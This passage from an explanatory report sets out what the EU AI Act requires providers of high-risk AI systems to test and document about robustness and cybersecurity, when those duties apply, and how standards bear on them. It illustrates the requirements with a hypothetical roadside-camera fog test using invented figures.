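| Models have become more robust since version 0.5, when the text-only gap was 19.8 points. | No. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. |
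| A system with a small gap is safe to use as an agent. | No. Agents are outside the test scope. |

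## The EU AI Act: what the law asks to be documented

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) will soon require companies that sell certain AI systems in Europe to make those systems robust, tell customers how robust they are, and keep records of the tests for the authorities. But the Act doesn't define robustness, and it leaves the choice of tests almost entirely to the company.

The duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as hiring, exam marking or managing road traffic. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices or lifts, that fall under the product laws in Annex I and need an outside safety assessment. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

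### Faults and attacks

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifetime. It then treats accidents and attacks separately.

Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider may achieve this with a backup or a fail-safe plan. A camera that detects that its view is obscured and alerts a human operator might therefore comply, even though the alert would not improve its score on a fog benchmark. Systems that keep learning after sale must also limit the risk that their own biased outputs will distort what they learn next.

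Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

This roughly matches the distinction between average-case and worst-case robustness, but some cases fit neither paragraph neatly. Fog, though not a fault in the ordinary sense, probably falls under paragraph 4, because recital 75 in the Act's explanatory preamble extends resilience to "unexpected situations" and the limits of a system's environment. It is less clear whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is an unauthorised third party.

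On measurement, Article 15 only requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. It doesn't oblige providers to use them.

### What the customer sees and what the authorities see

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough, but "robust to bad weather" would probably be insufficient because it gives no level.

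Annex IV covers the technical file, which the provider must complete before the system goes on sale and keep for ten years afterwards. The file must include:

- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, with an explanation of why they suit the system
- test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
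- the cybersecurity measures
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if there were none, a detailed description of how it met the requirements instead

Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, so they may not choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

The Act entitles deployers to less information about robustness than it gives the authorities. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to declare the metrics for accuracy, but doesn't require the same for robustness. Article 13 refers to "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity", where "its metrics" most naturally means the metrics for accuracy. Only Annex IV clearly requires metrics for robustness, and it covers technical documentation that the provider doesn't have to show to deployers. A deployer could therefore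 receive a robustness figure without learning how the provider calculated it.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the first date, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its preamble, this was because standards and national authorities were late in being established. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

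The amendments left the wording of Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV alone, but they changed who has to follow it and how:

- A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. New units of the same model are exempt too, so a camera first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a technical file. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
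- Machinery has joined cars and aircraft in a group of products to which Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly. The rules for machinery must reflect the same requirements by 2 August 2028.
- For other products under Annex I, the Commission may limit some of the duties where existing product law protects people equally well.
- Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, may fill in a simplified version of the technical file. The Commission has to design the form, which will decide how much detail about testing survives.
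- A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not extend to robustness.

### Where the standards stand

The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has a reference to it published in the Official Journal. A provider that then follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary.

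CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its legal effect from 14 October 2026. According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, it mainly supports Article 17. The standard gives no guidance on, for example, how much fog a company's camera should withstand.

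Robustness has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-2. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, the entry for the draft from the Serbian standards body, ISS. In June the Official Journal had still not cited the standard. The entry describes "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across all sectors, so the finished standard will probably leave the choice of corruptions and severity levels to the provider.

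The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, may go further. According to iTeh's catalogue entry, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a given measure achieves a given goal. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and publication is forecast for January 2027.

The process for developing these documents is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for a more open process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

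### What international documents add

The Act does not provide a list of perturbations, a severity scale or an attacker budget. Two existing documents help with parts of this, but neither is binding.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report, which sets no requirements. It groups test methods into statistical, formal and empirical, and describes a workflow from stating the robustness goal to interpreting the results. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a property such as stability holds for every input in a defined domain. A provider still has to choose the domain and the goal. The series therefore helps with the test procedure that Annex IV requires but doesn't establish what level of robustness is "appropriate".

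A provider can use the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, a US taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, to write a precise threat model and check for missing attacks. Its headings follow the parts of a threat model, and it has categories for most of the attacks in Article 15: poisoning, evasion (which includes adversarial examples) and privacy attacks. For generative AI it adds prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads. The taxonomy doesn't give a query budget, a maximum perturbation or a pass mark.

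A customer can make either document binding by writing it into a contract. But using them gives no presumption of conformity under the Act, because neither is a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal.

### A weather claim, rewritten

Suppose a company sells a roadside camera system that detects vehicles stopped on a motorway and warns the traffic control centre, and the company describes the system as "robust to bad weather". The system would probably be high-risk under Annex III, as a safety component in the management of road traffic. The same claim about a camera inside a car would fall under vehicle law instead. The table shows how the claim could be documented, using invented figures, and is not legal advice.

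| Item | Entry | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn of a stopped vehicle up to 150 m from the camera within 10 seconds | Article 13(3)(b)(i) |
| Corruptions | Simulated fog and rain, each added separately to daytime video; program version and settings attached | Annex IV, point 2(g) |
| Levels | Fog with visibility of 500, 200 and 100 m; rain of 5, 20 and 50 mm per hour | Annex IV, point 2(g); Article 13(3)(b)(ii) |
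| Invariant | The correct answer: the vehicle is still there, so the warning is still due, even if people can't see the vehicle in the video | Annex IV, point 2(g) |
| Metric | Share of stopped vehicles detected; false alarms per camera per day | Annex IV, points 2(g) and 4 |
| Pass mark | At least 90% detected and at most one false alarm a day, fixed before the test | Article 9(8) |
| Result | 600 stopped vehicles, all 150 m away, at 12 sites. Clear: 97%. Fog: 96%, 91%, 62%. Rain: 96.5%, 93%, 83%. At most 0.8 false alarms a day at the levels that passed | Articles 13(3)(b)(ii) and 15(3) |
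| Known limits | Fails the pass mark at 100 m visibility and at 50 mm of rain per hour. Not tested in snow, at night, with a dirty lens or in real fog | Article 13(3)(b)(ii) and (iii); Annex IV, point 3 |
| Record | Test log and report, dated and signed by the test manager | Annex IV, point 2(g) |

No provision mentions an invariant by name, so placing it under "testing procedures" is an interpretation. The choice of invariant affects the result. If the provider left out every video in which people can't see the vehicle, the 62% would probably rise, but the road operator needs to know about those vehicles too.

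The levels are physical quantities, as in AegisBench's low-light test, so the operator can compare them with a local weather station's readings. Fog still needs a distance as well. If visibility $V$ is the distance over which fog removes 95% of a light beam, the share that gets through over a distance $d$ is

$$t=0.05^{\,d/V}$$

With a visibility of 200 m, about 11% of the light from a vehicle 150 m away gets through directly, compared with 47% from a vehicle 50 m away.

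The pass at 200 m visibility is also uncertain. With 600 vehicles, a result of 91% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the true rate could be below 90%. The margin is probably wider than that because the vehicles come from only 12 sites. The Act requires a probabilistic threshold but doesn't specify whether the estimate or its lower confidence limit has to reach it.

The entry covers only weather. It provides no evidence about someone who tampers with the video feed or puts a pattern on a vehicle to hide it from the detector. Article 15(5) would need a separate entry with a threat model and, preferably, adaptive attacks.

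### Should the law fix the tests?

The main argument for open-ended duties is that high-risk systems have little in common. They range from software that sorts job applications to AI used in lifts, so no single perturbation, such as fog or paraphrasing, would suit them all. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the Act's method to European product safety rules, which pair a legal requirement with technical standards. Standards are also easier to revise than a regulation. If a law had prescribed ImageNet-C in 2019, many models would now be tested on kinds of corruption common in their training data, and developers would have had a strong incentive to train for the test.

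The argument against is that two companies can both comply using tests that can't be compared. Suppose a competitor tests its camera in the same simulated fog, with 200 m visibility, but places the vehicles 50 m away. More than four times as much light reaches its camera directly, so the competitor could report a higher detection rate with a worse detector. Both companies would have a metric, a procedure and a signed report. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions, and both could answer yes. For most uses in Annex III, including road traffic, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the test before the system goes on sale.

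EU lawmakers accept part of this objection. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, acknowledges that timely standards and guidance are important to reduce "divergent interpretation and uneven application" of the rules. General standards will not solve the problem if they do not specify the levels either.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about fixing the same tests for every product and the second is about comparing similar products. A general standard could require every provider to state its chosen perturbations, levels, metric and pass rule in the instructions for use. This would work for both lifts and cameras, and the motorway operator would at least see that one company had tested at 150 m and the other at 50 m. A narrower standard for roadside cameras could then fix the distances and fog levels.
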